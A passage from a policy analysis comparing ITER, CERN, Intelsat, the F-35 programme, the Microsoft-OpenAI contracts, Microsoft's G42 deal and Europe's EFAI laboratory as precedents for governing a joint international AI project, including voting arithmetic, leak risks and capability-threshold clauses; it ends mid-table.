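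The Council attributed the failure of the old schedule to the pandemic, late manufacturing, difficult assembly and these defects, according to ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*. It did not list the regulator as a cause, but it may have been reluctant to criticise its host in public. Some of the work on the new design answers ASN's objections, so the hold may have caused some delay. It may also have saved time, because ITER would have had to cut the first sectors apart if it had welded them before it understood the faults.

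The permission could start to affect the schedule soon. By July 2026, ITER had put six of the nine modules into the pit and expected to install the last about a year later (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). After some further preparation, the next major step will be welding the vessel.

### Why ITER had to obey

ITER's safety duty is fully binding. Its seven members include three of the world's most powerful states, but even together they could not authorise the start of welding by a vote. ASNR inspected the site five times in 2025 and criticised ITER for paying too little attention to the effects of its many design changes.

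This strength comes partly from the treaty, in which the members accepted French law before they had spent much money. It also comes from a regulator that existed before ITER, employs its own experts and does not report to the Council. The regulator set its condition in 2013, more than eight years before having to apply it, and gave its reasons in writing. Anthropic had far less notice of the licence requirement that Washington imposed in June 2026.

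France also has little to gain from hiding faults. French residents would suffer most from a release of radioactive material, and Article 16 requires France to take over the site and dismantle it when the experiments end. The Dutch government had more to hide after the Khan leak. But France's interests are mixed, because it campaigned to host ITER and benefits from the jobs. The regulator's independence from ministers therefore matters as much as the country's interest in safety.

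Openness also makes ITER easier to regulate. Members must make confidential information about their components available to ITER when regulators need it for safety. A regulator could not easily examine a project that kept its central technology secret from the host.

Host-state law applies mainly to what happens on the site. ASNR can stop a weld in Provence, but it has no power over what Chinese or American scientists do at home with what they learned there. If the host had a suitable law and an independent regulator, an AI project could adopt ITER's clause and give that regulator the power to stop a training run. The regulator still could not stop a member from using a copy of the weights it had taken home.

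### CERN's rule of publication

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. Under Article II, the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Each member state has one vote on the CERN Council, which decides most questions by simple majority. Members contribute mainly cash, roughly in proportion to national income.

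These two rules remove most of the problems that troubled Urenco. CERN's central research does not depend on secrecy, so it does not need a committee to decide which nationalities may see it. Under the convention, physicists are meant to take home everything they learn there. Some of CERN's technology, such as radiation-resistant electronics, has military uses and is still subject to export controls.

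CERN straddles the French-Swiss border and sets its own safety rules, though the two countries' radiation authorities supervise it under a 2010 joint agreement. It is therefore a weaker example than ITER of a project subject to a host state's law.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" usually copy CERN's pooled funding and shared machines. If such a laboratory also adopted CERN's rule of publishing its results, it would release any dangerous capability it developed. Without that rule, it would need clearances, classification and limits on access. CERN has managed without these, so its success would be little evidence of whether they would work.

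### Two responses to Russia's invasion

Russia had observer status at CERN and a cooperation agreement, but was never a member state. Its institutes helped build and run experiments. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status. It later decided not to renew the agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists working for Russian institutes lost their access. However, CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre at Dubna, near Moscow.

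ITER has kept Russia as a full member. Russian representatives attended the Council's June 2026 meeting along with those of the other six members (ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council* (2026)). Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) presents the project as an exception to the EU's sanctions.

The difference comes largely from the two agreements. CERN could wait for a contract to expire, but ITER's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and adding one would require every member, including Russia, to ratify an amendment. The EU, as host, cannot withdraw. The other members have been able to since 2017, but they would still owe their share of the construction cost.

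Contributions in kind also bind the members together. By the end of 2025, 16 gyrotrons, which heat the gas with microwaves, had reached the site, and Russia had supplied eight of them. Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026) cites a report by the Russian news agency TASS that Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy director-general for science, said in December 2026 that the project could not go on without Russia. He had reason to be polite, since he was speaking at a congress in St Petersburg, but replacing a supplier of specialised parts would certainly be slow and expensive.

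For a fusion reactor, this durability is mostly an advantage. The other members can keep working with Russia because Russia gains little of military value from the project. A joint AI project with the same rules would have to keep sharing its work with a member that had become an enemy, or break its own treaty. CERN could end its agreement with Russia more easily, but it also could not take back what Russian scientists had already learned. This was not a security problem for either project because neither had given its partners a dangerous capability.

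## Intelsat and the AI projects modelled on it

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Like ITER, it was a joint project of many governments, but its members planned to sell what they built, and one member held most of the votes. Some researchers therefore think it is a better model than CERN for a joint AI project.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the United States did not build the network alone, though it could have. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick success that would also win friends in developing countries. It expected that otherwise the telephone company AT&T would build a network serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications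 Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the President, to set up a global system with other countries. The United States and other countries signed interim agreements in 1964.

### Votes in proportion to telephone traffic

The agreements, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs and ownership and its number of votes. The negotiators based the quotas on each country's expected use of the system, which they estimated from figures for long-distance telephone calls. Comsat, voting for the United States, had 61.0 of the 100 votes. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75.

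A committee of the members ran Intelsat. The committee had to seek unanimous decisions and usually reached them, but the agreement let it vote when it could not.

| Decision | Votes needed | Who could supply them in 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | The United States alone |
| Fourteen listed matters, such as the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 | The United States with, for example, Britain and France (14.5) |
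| Some of those matters after 60 days without a decision | The largest member's votes plus 8.5 | The United States with Canada, Australia and Japan (exactly 8.5) |

The other members had 39 votes in total, so they could pass nothing without the United States. The European members had 30.5 and could block an important decision by voting together, but on budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites they could do so for only 60 days. After that, the United States could seek the votes it needed from Canada, Australia and Japan, which it had insisted on bringing into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Britain's 8.4 votes were 0.1 short of the lower threshold, so its support alone could not pass an American proposal.

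The 60-day rule favoured launching satellites. If a joint AI project used the same rule to decide whether to release a model, its largest member could wait out its partners' safety objections.

Newcomers could together hold no more than 17 per cent, and every founder's quota shrank in proportion to make room for them. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83 per cent of 61.0, or about 50.6. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, but the treaty's annex and a legal note of the time, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), give 61.0. A starting share of 60.1 could have fallen to 49.9, leaving the United States without a majority.

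Comsat also managed the system. It prepared the budgets, chose most of the contractors and recommended which satellites to build, while the committee set policy and approved any contract above $500,000. Comsat, the largest voter, therefore controlled much of the information the other members relied on when they voted.

### What members could learn

Members had a right to use the technology they paid for. Contractors generally had to disclose to the committee every invention and all technical data from their Intelsat work. Any member, and any company in its territory, could then use them royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own system. If a member needed a contractor's existing technology to use the new work, the contractor had to license it on fair terms.

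The rule excluded anything to do with launching, so the United States did not share its rocket technology, which could also be used for missiles. Forethought reports that American export controls on military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, also made it hard for Intelsat, as an international organisation, to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

Intelsat is therefore weak evidence that a joint project can protect dangerous knowledge, since the United States left the most dangerous part out of the project. An AI project might have no separate dangerous part to leave out, because a single general model can both write ordinary software and break into computer networks, and the skills overlap.

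American control of rockets also helped Intelsat keep its near-monopoly. The treaty's stated aim was a single global system, and from 1965 a presidential directive barred the launch of rival communications satellites from the United States. Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979.

### The American retreat in 1973

The 1964 agreements were explicitly temporary. European governments accepted American control partly because they expected to negotiate better terms once their own technology had improved. The permanent agreements came into force in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. They also gave every member state one vote in a new assembly and allowed separate regional systems under certain conditions.

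The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, but by then it had secured most of what it wanted. Intelsat had reached global coverage in 1969, with the high-orbit satellites that Washington preferred. The important decisions had been made early. The same may be true of advanced AI, and a partner that accepts a minority role in return for a better deal later could find that nothing important remains to be decided. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might also refuse to give up control later if its lead in AI had grown.

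### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill based a detailed design on the precedent in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He offers the design tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build its models and would pay for much larger training runs than the companies could manage alone.

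The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had stopped training the most powerful models and had not attacked members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty attached to the plan would still let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that broke the limit would lose access to AI trade and their share of the profits. Chips would thus play the part that rockets played for Intelsat, except that the United States cannot make the best ones without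 its allies. MacAskill counts this dependence as a reason Washington might accept partners.

Intelsat's members had a right to inventions and technical data, but the draft treaty does not grant members the knowledge behind the models, which the project would own. Members would instead get profits, influence, access to the models and the right to buy advanced chips. Withholding that knowledge would reduce leakage, but it would also make it harder for the smaller partners to judge what they were voting on.

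### How far 52 per cent goes

The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision, because the others would never hold more than 48 per cent of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or changing the values it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.67 percentage points, and the other founders would together hold 15. If no country outside the founding group supported the proposal, any one of them with more than a third of a percentage point could defeat it.

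This calculation depends on which shares carry votes. The plan does not make clear whether the 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing does. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, and nobody can vote with shares that the project has not yet sold. The table is based on the assumption that two-thirds means two-thirds of the shares that carry votes.

| Shares that vote | Total points | American share of the vote | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
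|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.67 |
| Founders' shares and the 23 per cent, if countries buy all of it | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders' shares and the reserved 10 per cent | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States would hold two-thirds of the votes by itself whenever the voting shares added up to 78 per cent of equity or less. This would be true on the first day, before any of the 23 per cent was sold, and would remain true if companies bought most of those shares. If the threshold were instead two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, the United States would always need 14.67 percentage points from other countries.

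A second test would limit American power more reliably by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Any four of the eight allies could therefore block a decision, and New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Japan's. But this test appears only in MacAskill's main text. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes and does not mention the founders. Under the draft, if only 67 or 77 points were cast, the United States could release a model's weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support. Adding the founders' test to the treaty would prevent this.

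The list of major decisions omits starting or pausing a particular training run, so the United States could probably decide those alone, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. The list also omits approving training runs outside the project, so the United States, which has the most AI companies, could exempt them from the ban.

Enforcing the ban would require a two-thirds vote. The United States, the largest member, could block that vote, so the ban would bind only the other members. The 1964 agreements at least provided for an impartial tribunal to settle legal disputes, while MacAskill's draft has none. He relies instead on physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

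### Rival designs

Two earlier proposals focus on the project's purpose and leave open most of how it would be governed. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would develop advanced AI while its members banned all such work elsewhere in the world. In 2024 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, suggested a "CERN for AI", in which countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop the technology safely and securely. Both proposals aim to end the race by merging the competing projects. But MAGIC depends on a worldwide ban, which would be harder to obtain than an agreement among nine allies.

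Other designs give more detail about who would hold power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes a partnership of middle-sized powers without the United States or China. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues for a company whose shares anyone in the world can buy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, organised like the F-35 fighter programme.

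| Design | Who decides | Who could enforce safety | Who gets the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, with allied consent on major decisions | Two-thirds of the votes, so never against the United States | The project owns the models, and members buy access |
| MAGIC | The member states together | Each member, by banning outside work at home | The consortium alone, with benefits shared |
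| Abecassis and colleagues | Appointed managers under member states, with no voting rule set | Nobody named | Members, on terms the founders would settle |
| Bostrom | Shareholders and directors | The government of the host country | The company, which sells its products |
| Belfield | The United States, after consulting its allies | The United States and a separate inspectorate | Partners, in tiers |

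Bostrom's company could issue several classes of share. He suggests, as an illustration, one vote for a class A share, ten for class B and 1,000 for class C. Classes B and C would be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Suppose the company issued a million class A shares, 50,000 class B and 1,000 class C. The class C shares would make up about 0.1 per cent of the total but carry 40 per cent of the votes. His suggested limit of 20 per cent on any one country's holding would therefore do little to restrict its power unless the limit also applied to votes.

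In Bostrom's proposal, the host government would control safety, rather than the shareholders. It could ban a product, stop the development of stronger models and vet staff, as it could with any company on its territory. This makes Bostrom's safety duties easier to enforce than MacAskill's, because the government would not need to win a vote inside the project. But enforcement would depend on a single state. Bostrom wants the host to promise not to seize the company or force foreigners to sell their shares, and he suggests placing some data centres abroad to make the promise more credible.

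### A project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues note that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. They argue that middle-sized countries that buy American or Chinese models risk losing access, while those that refuse them risk falling behind. These countries could pool public supercomputers, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China.

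The blueprint gives less detail about control. It calls for appointed managers to make quick decisions under the supervision of member states, but it doesn't specify voting rules or vetoes. Founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and that choice would settle most questions about leakage. Responsible development is one of the project's goals, but no member could enforce it against another.

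The case for such a project grew stronger in June 2026, when US export controls cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5. Days later, Leicht's essay *The Moonshot* (2026) estimated that a serious attempt would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. That includes $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres, about $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for measures to keep voters' support, such as electricity subsidies. The Oxford blueprint projects $20.6 billion for a leading computing cluster in 2028 and $6.6 billion for a training run. Leicht's estimate is more useful to a government deciding whether to start, because he is trying to price a whole competitor rather than single items.

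Leicht expects Washington to try to break up the coalition by offering individual members better terms. To discourage members from leaving, he proposes that each country pay in early and forfeit its stake if it withdraws. This is a stronger commitment than a treaty clause that allows withdrawal on notice, but it doesn't protect the coalition's know-how.

Leicht's project would depend on hiring researchers from American laboratories, who would bring their former employers' methods with them, a practice he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Car-making skills passed from joint ventures to their Chinese partners in the same way. Any successful joint AI project could lose its own methods this way too. Leicht doubts that governments will ever pay for the plan.

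### The F-35 and Turkey's removal

Belfield rejects CERN as a model because particle physics has little military use. He prefers the F-35 programme, in which the American company Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft with money and parts from allied countries. The partners joined in three tiers according to how much they paid, and their tier affected how much technology they received, how they could bid for work and how soon they would get aircraft.

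In Belfield's AI version, allied governments would help pay for computing clusters in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. He expects Washington would notify and consult its partners but keep the final decision, because it would not accept being outvoted. He thinks the allies' ability to object or leave would still restrain Washington, which would need their money, chips and researchers.

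Paying for the F-35 did not entitle partner countries to its source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build the software. Britain, the only partner in the top tier, threatened in 2006 not to buy the aircraft unless it could operate and maintain its own fleet independently. It signed up later that year after receiving assurances. But in 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the code, and that the United States would make the upgrades itself and distribute them.

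Partners have more say over the aircraft's mission data, the files that help it recognise threats such as enemy radars. Britain and Australia prepare theirs in a shared laboratory at an American air base in Florida, and Norway and Italy have a similar arrangement. This is close to black-box supply, though each customer can adjust the product somewhat on the supplier's premises. Partners can fly the aircraft but depend on the United States for software updates and spare parts.

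Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that the arrangement lets the leading partner expel another. Turkey had joined in 2002, planned to buy about 100 aircraft and made more than 900 of their parts. It then bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system's radar, and the technicians who came with it, to learn how to detect the F-35. The first S-400 parts reached Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the programme. Turkish pilots and engineers training in the United States had to leave, and the aircraft built for Turkey never went there.

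The removal worked well as information control because it came before delivery, while the United States still had the aircraft, and because Turkey had never had the source code. But the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving Turkey's share of the manufacturing elsewhere, and Turkish firms kept supplying parts for some time.

ITER's members cannot expel Russia, but the United States could act against Turkey within days because it controlled the technology and did not need Turkey's consent. However, a leading state with the power to expel a partner for leaking can also use that power against a partner that disagrees with it, and the partner would have no vote or court to protect it.

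### Whether more members mean more leaks

Bostrom argues that an international laboratory would find it very hard to keep secrets. Its staff would come from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and a spy among them could steal insights, code or a whole model before anyone had made it safe. MacAskill also lists weaker security as a drawback of an international project compared with a purely American one.

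If each country that holds the project's secrets has a 3 per cent chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others, the annual risk is 3 per cent with one country and about 24 per cent with nine. But if the joint project replaces eight companies that would each have run the same risk, the chance of at least one leak without the project would have been about 22 per cent. Whether a joint project makes leaks more likely therefore depends heavily on what it replaces and on whether every member needs to hold the secrets.

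Belfield replies that close allies already share military intelligence, and that the project could keep its clusters in one country under strict security. He ranks an allied project below a national one for security but above private companies. In 2024, none of those companies met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

The reply is persuasive about weights and data centres, which one host can guard, but less so about people, because the wartime project also had one main host and still accepted a partner's vetting. As the host takes more control over access, the other partners can check less for themselves, and the project becomes more like an American one with foreign investors.

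### Whether one project concentrates too much power

A single project with the sole right to build the strongest models might abuse that position, or make a mistake that no competitor could correct. Concentration of power is one of MacAskill's main hesitations about such a project, compared with well-regulated private development. He thinks the danger would be greater with an American government project, and that allies would insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. Belfield adds that a government would find it harder to hide a training run or plan a surprise attack if foreign partners had to take part.

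How much this helps depends on what partners can do with what they learn. In Belfield's design, they would learn of a dangerous decision and could protest or withdraw. In MacAskill's, they could block a release if the founders' test is in the treaty, but they could not vote down an ordinary decision. Bostrom would spread influence among investors, though the wealthy would have much more than others. A single company protected from rivals would still hold great power, so he leaves open whether there should be one company or several.

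The argument for accepting a monopoly is that a developer with a large lead can pause to test a model without being overtaken. Bostrom points out that founding an international laboratory would not create that lead, since companies and rival states could continue their own work. Intelsat, for example, had a small Soviet competitor from the early 1970s. The safety benefit therefore comes mostly from the ban on outside training, and the joint project would add little to safety if the ban failed.

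### Whether an inspectorate would be enough

A ban does not necessarily require a joint laboratory. Belfield describes an arrangement in which each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency modelled on the IAEA would check that the national rules work. Only countries that passed would be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He thinks this is practical because the chip industry is concentrated. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

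An inspectorate would make it much easier to control sensitive information, because its members would not need to share weights or training methods. Nuclear inspectors can similarly check an enrichment plant without learning how to build a centrifuge. An inspectorate would also leave several developers in business, which reduces the concentration of power.

It would do less about the race, because approved companies would still compete. Countries without such companies would gain no say over the models and no share in the profits. Bostrom expects that such an agency could take years or decades to build and would still struggle with enforcement and technical expertise. Belfield accepts that his institutions may take that long, but argues that governments can build them in steps, starting with the national institutes that already test models.

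Belfield proposes the inspectorate alongside the allied project. The ban MacAskill proposes on large training runs would do little unless someone could check for secret ones, including in the United States. A joint project that bound its members to such a ban would therefore need an inspectorate, though the inspectorate could begin work without the project.

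## AI partnerships that already share control

No one has built the joint AI projects that researchers have designed, but some smaller partnerships already divide control over advanced AI. Microsoft uses OpenAI's models under a contract that the two companies keep rewriting, and has an agreement with the Emirati company G42 about running American technology in the Gulf. In December 2026, seven European countries launched a research laboratory.

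### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

In July 2019, Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing, and Microsoft wanted technology to sell. But OpenAI's charter commits it to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it offered to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI tied Microsoft's rights to a capability threshold. A clause of this kind needs a description of the capability, someone to judge whether a model has reached it, and a list of rights that change when it does. Most licences end on a date, which is easy to check. A threshold is based on the power of the technology, which is what the partners care about, but they may disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

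The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or the wages they pay, or whether a system that beats people at every desk job but can't fix a roof would qualify.

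OpenAI and Microsoft later tried a definition of AGI that was easier to measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, relays a report that their 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion in total. But profit is a poor measure of capability, because a model that its developer withholds for being too good at hacking might earn very little.

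Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. A declaration could have ended or changed Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI had a reason to declare early, and Fortune (2025) reports that this worried Microsoft. The agreement of 28 October 2025 therefore added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms but did not explain who would choose the experts or what evidence they would see.

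The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, in an amendment that Microsoft summarised the same day.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has a licence through 2032, including for models built after AGI; it is exclusive until AGI | Microsoft has a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive |
| Sale of model access to developers | Through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, except for US national security customers | Through any cloud |
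| Research methods | Microsoft has rights until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Subject to computing thresholds until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

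The AGI clause no longer applies to the payments, and the exclusive rights that would have lasted until AGI are also gone. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, but the panel may still have a role in deciding when Microsoft loses its rights to OpenAI's research methods. The April summary does not mention those methods, and in February the companies had confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged.

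The April amendment was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). A joint statement published by OpenAI in February had confirmed Microsoft's exclusive licence, which ended two months later. The partners bargained away most of the AGI clause before anyone had used it, much as Britain bargained away its veto over the American bomb.

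### Methods, weights and silence

The October terms divided OpenAI's knowledge into two groups. The research group, which had the earlier end date, covered OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, along with models intended only for research or internal use. It excluded model architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

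Someone worried mainly about misuse would probably have restricted the weights first, but the companies' choice makes commercial sense. Weights lose value when a better model appears, whereas the methods would help Microsoft build its own successor, and the same agreement freed it to pursue AGI alone or with others. Microsoft will lose the right to use the models when the licence ends, but its staff will still know the methods.

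A joint AI project could use a capability threshold for safety. For instance, partners might lose access to a model's weights once the model could break into company networks without human help. But the incentives would be different. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the danger was a premature declaration, which a panel can catch by checking the claim. A developer that expected new restrictions would gain from not reporting that its model had crossed the threshold. The panel's announced task was only to verify OpenAI's declaration, so it could have done nothing if OpenAI had not made one. Britain and West Germany had the same problem when the Dutch failed to report Khan. A safety panel would need the power to test models without waiting for the developer to report.

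The published terms also put few limits on a model that has crossed the threshold. Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the announcement did not specify who decides what is appropriate.

### A safety board that one partner could bypass

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review safety, which Microsoft (2023) described in its response to the UK AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in further products. By 2023, they had put several models through the process, including GPT-4.

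Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which covers an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

The investigation's account deserves weight because it drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, since the review could have come later. If the account is accurate, the board depended on each company submitting its own plans. Microsoft had the model and a search engine to run it in, so it could start the test without OpenAI's cooperation. A board with equal votes for both companies would have had the same weakness.

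### Microsoft and G42 in Abu Dhabi

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft took a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Three months earlier, the chairman of a US congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its links with China. G42 had already said that it was phasing out Chinese hardware.

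Microsoft and G42 made the investment together with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is a contract between the two companies, which they wrote in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. It covers security, export-control compliance, customer identity checks, and responsible use of AI. The companies announced it without publishing the text, so outsiders could not judge how strict the duties were.

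Microsoft described the agreement as binding. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. This meets half of the test for a binding safety obligation, because someone other than G42 can enforce it. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and earns money from its business, so it has reasons to overlook a breach. A penalty would also come after any leak.

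The US government has a stronger means of control because G42 and Microsoft need licences to bring advanced American chips into the Emirates. In November 2025 Microsoft reported that its licences under the Biden administration had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. Licences granted that September allowed it to add the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft operates these chips itself, and its customers use the models through its cloud.

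Later that November the Commerce Department also approved exports to G42 itself. G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. By then G42 was building a much larger site, a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati governments had announced in May 2025. Its planned capacity was five gigawatts, one of which was for Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

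Washington can attach conditions to each shipment and refuse the next one if G42 breaks them. This gives it considerable power while the campus is growing and G42 needs more chips, but less once the halls are full, although G42 will still want newer chips. The site is also under Emirati law, and the state that could seize the chips has close ties to the company running it. The contract and the licences are therefore better at discouraging a breach than at stopping one.

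### The European Future AI laboratory

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory, based on open science, for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have.

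Its founding private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl supermarkets. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, also for five years. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously.

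The founders put the first phase's total at more than €1 billion. Leicht estimated that a serious European-style competitor to the American laboratories would cost about $500 billion over four years, so EFAI cannot be one. It aims instead to find approaches beyond today's large language models. This makes it less likely to produce a dangerous capability soon, though a breakthrough could change that.

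The project is already late. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the European Frontier AI Initiative, apparently the same project under an earlier name, would launch in late March. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* now gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

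EFAI's decision rights are not yet settled in law. The founders want to create a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU states can form to run a digital project together. The Commission has promised to speed up approval, but the consortium does not exist yet. Its statutes will have to specify how members vote, who can block a decision and what happens when a member leaves.

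Under the 2022 EU decision that created these consortia, member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much other members pay. The Commission has no vote, but it can veto decisions about work financed from the EU programmes it manages. AMD and Schwarz Digits therefore could not outvote the governments inside the consortium, even though private partners are providing most of the announced cash. This protection would matter less if the consortium only supplied public computing power to a laboratory with its own board.

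The rules on publication, security and safety are also unsettled. The founders have announced open science as a principle, which could mean publishing papers, code or weights. Each choice would have different consequences if the laboratory built a model that could find and exploit software flaws. CFG, a European think tank that supports the project, listed appropriate security measures and agile governance among the things the project would need to succeed. A laboratory that decides what to withhold only after making a dangerous discovery will face pressure from researchers who joined expecting to publish.

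Outside the project, the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines, and it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. But the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so it would apply to EFAI mainly when the laboratory released something. If the release included the weights, withdrawing the model would not recover them.

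The Commission would also be enforcing the law against a laboratory it helped to launch. EFAI's founders could give an independent body, like ITER's French regulator, the power to stop a training run or a release. This would be easiest now, while they are still writing the rules.

### The September call and the Paris Declaration

Governments made two joint statements on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. In one, on 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of the most capable models. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), they wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international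 body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

This resembles the inspectorate Belfield proposes. But the statement is a request, and other governments would still have to agree on the thresholds and decide who would judge them.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Nine governments signed it, along with nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has more detailed commitments.

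| Government | September call | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
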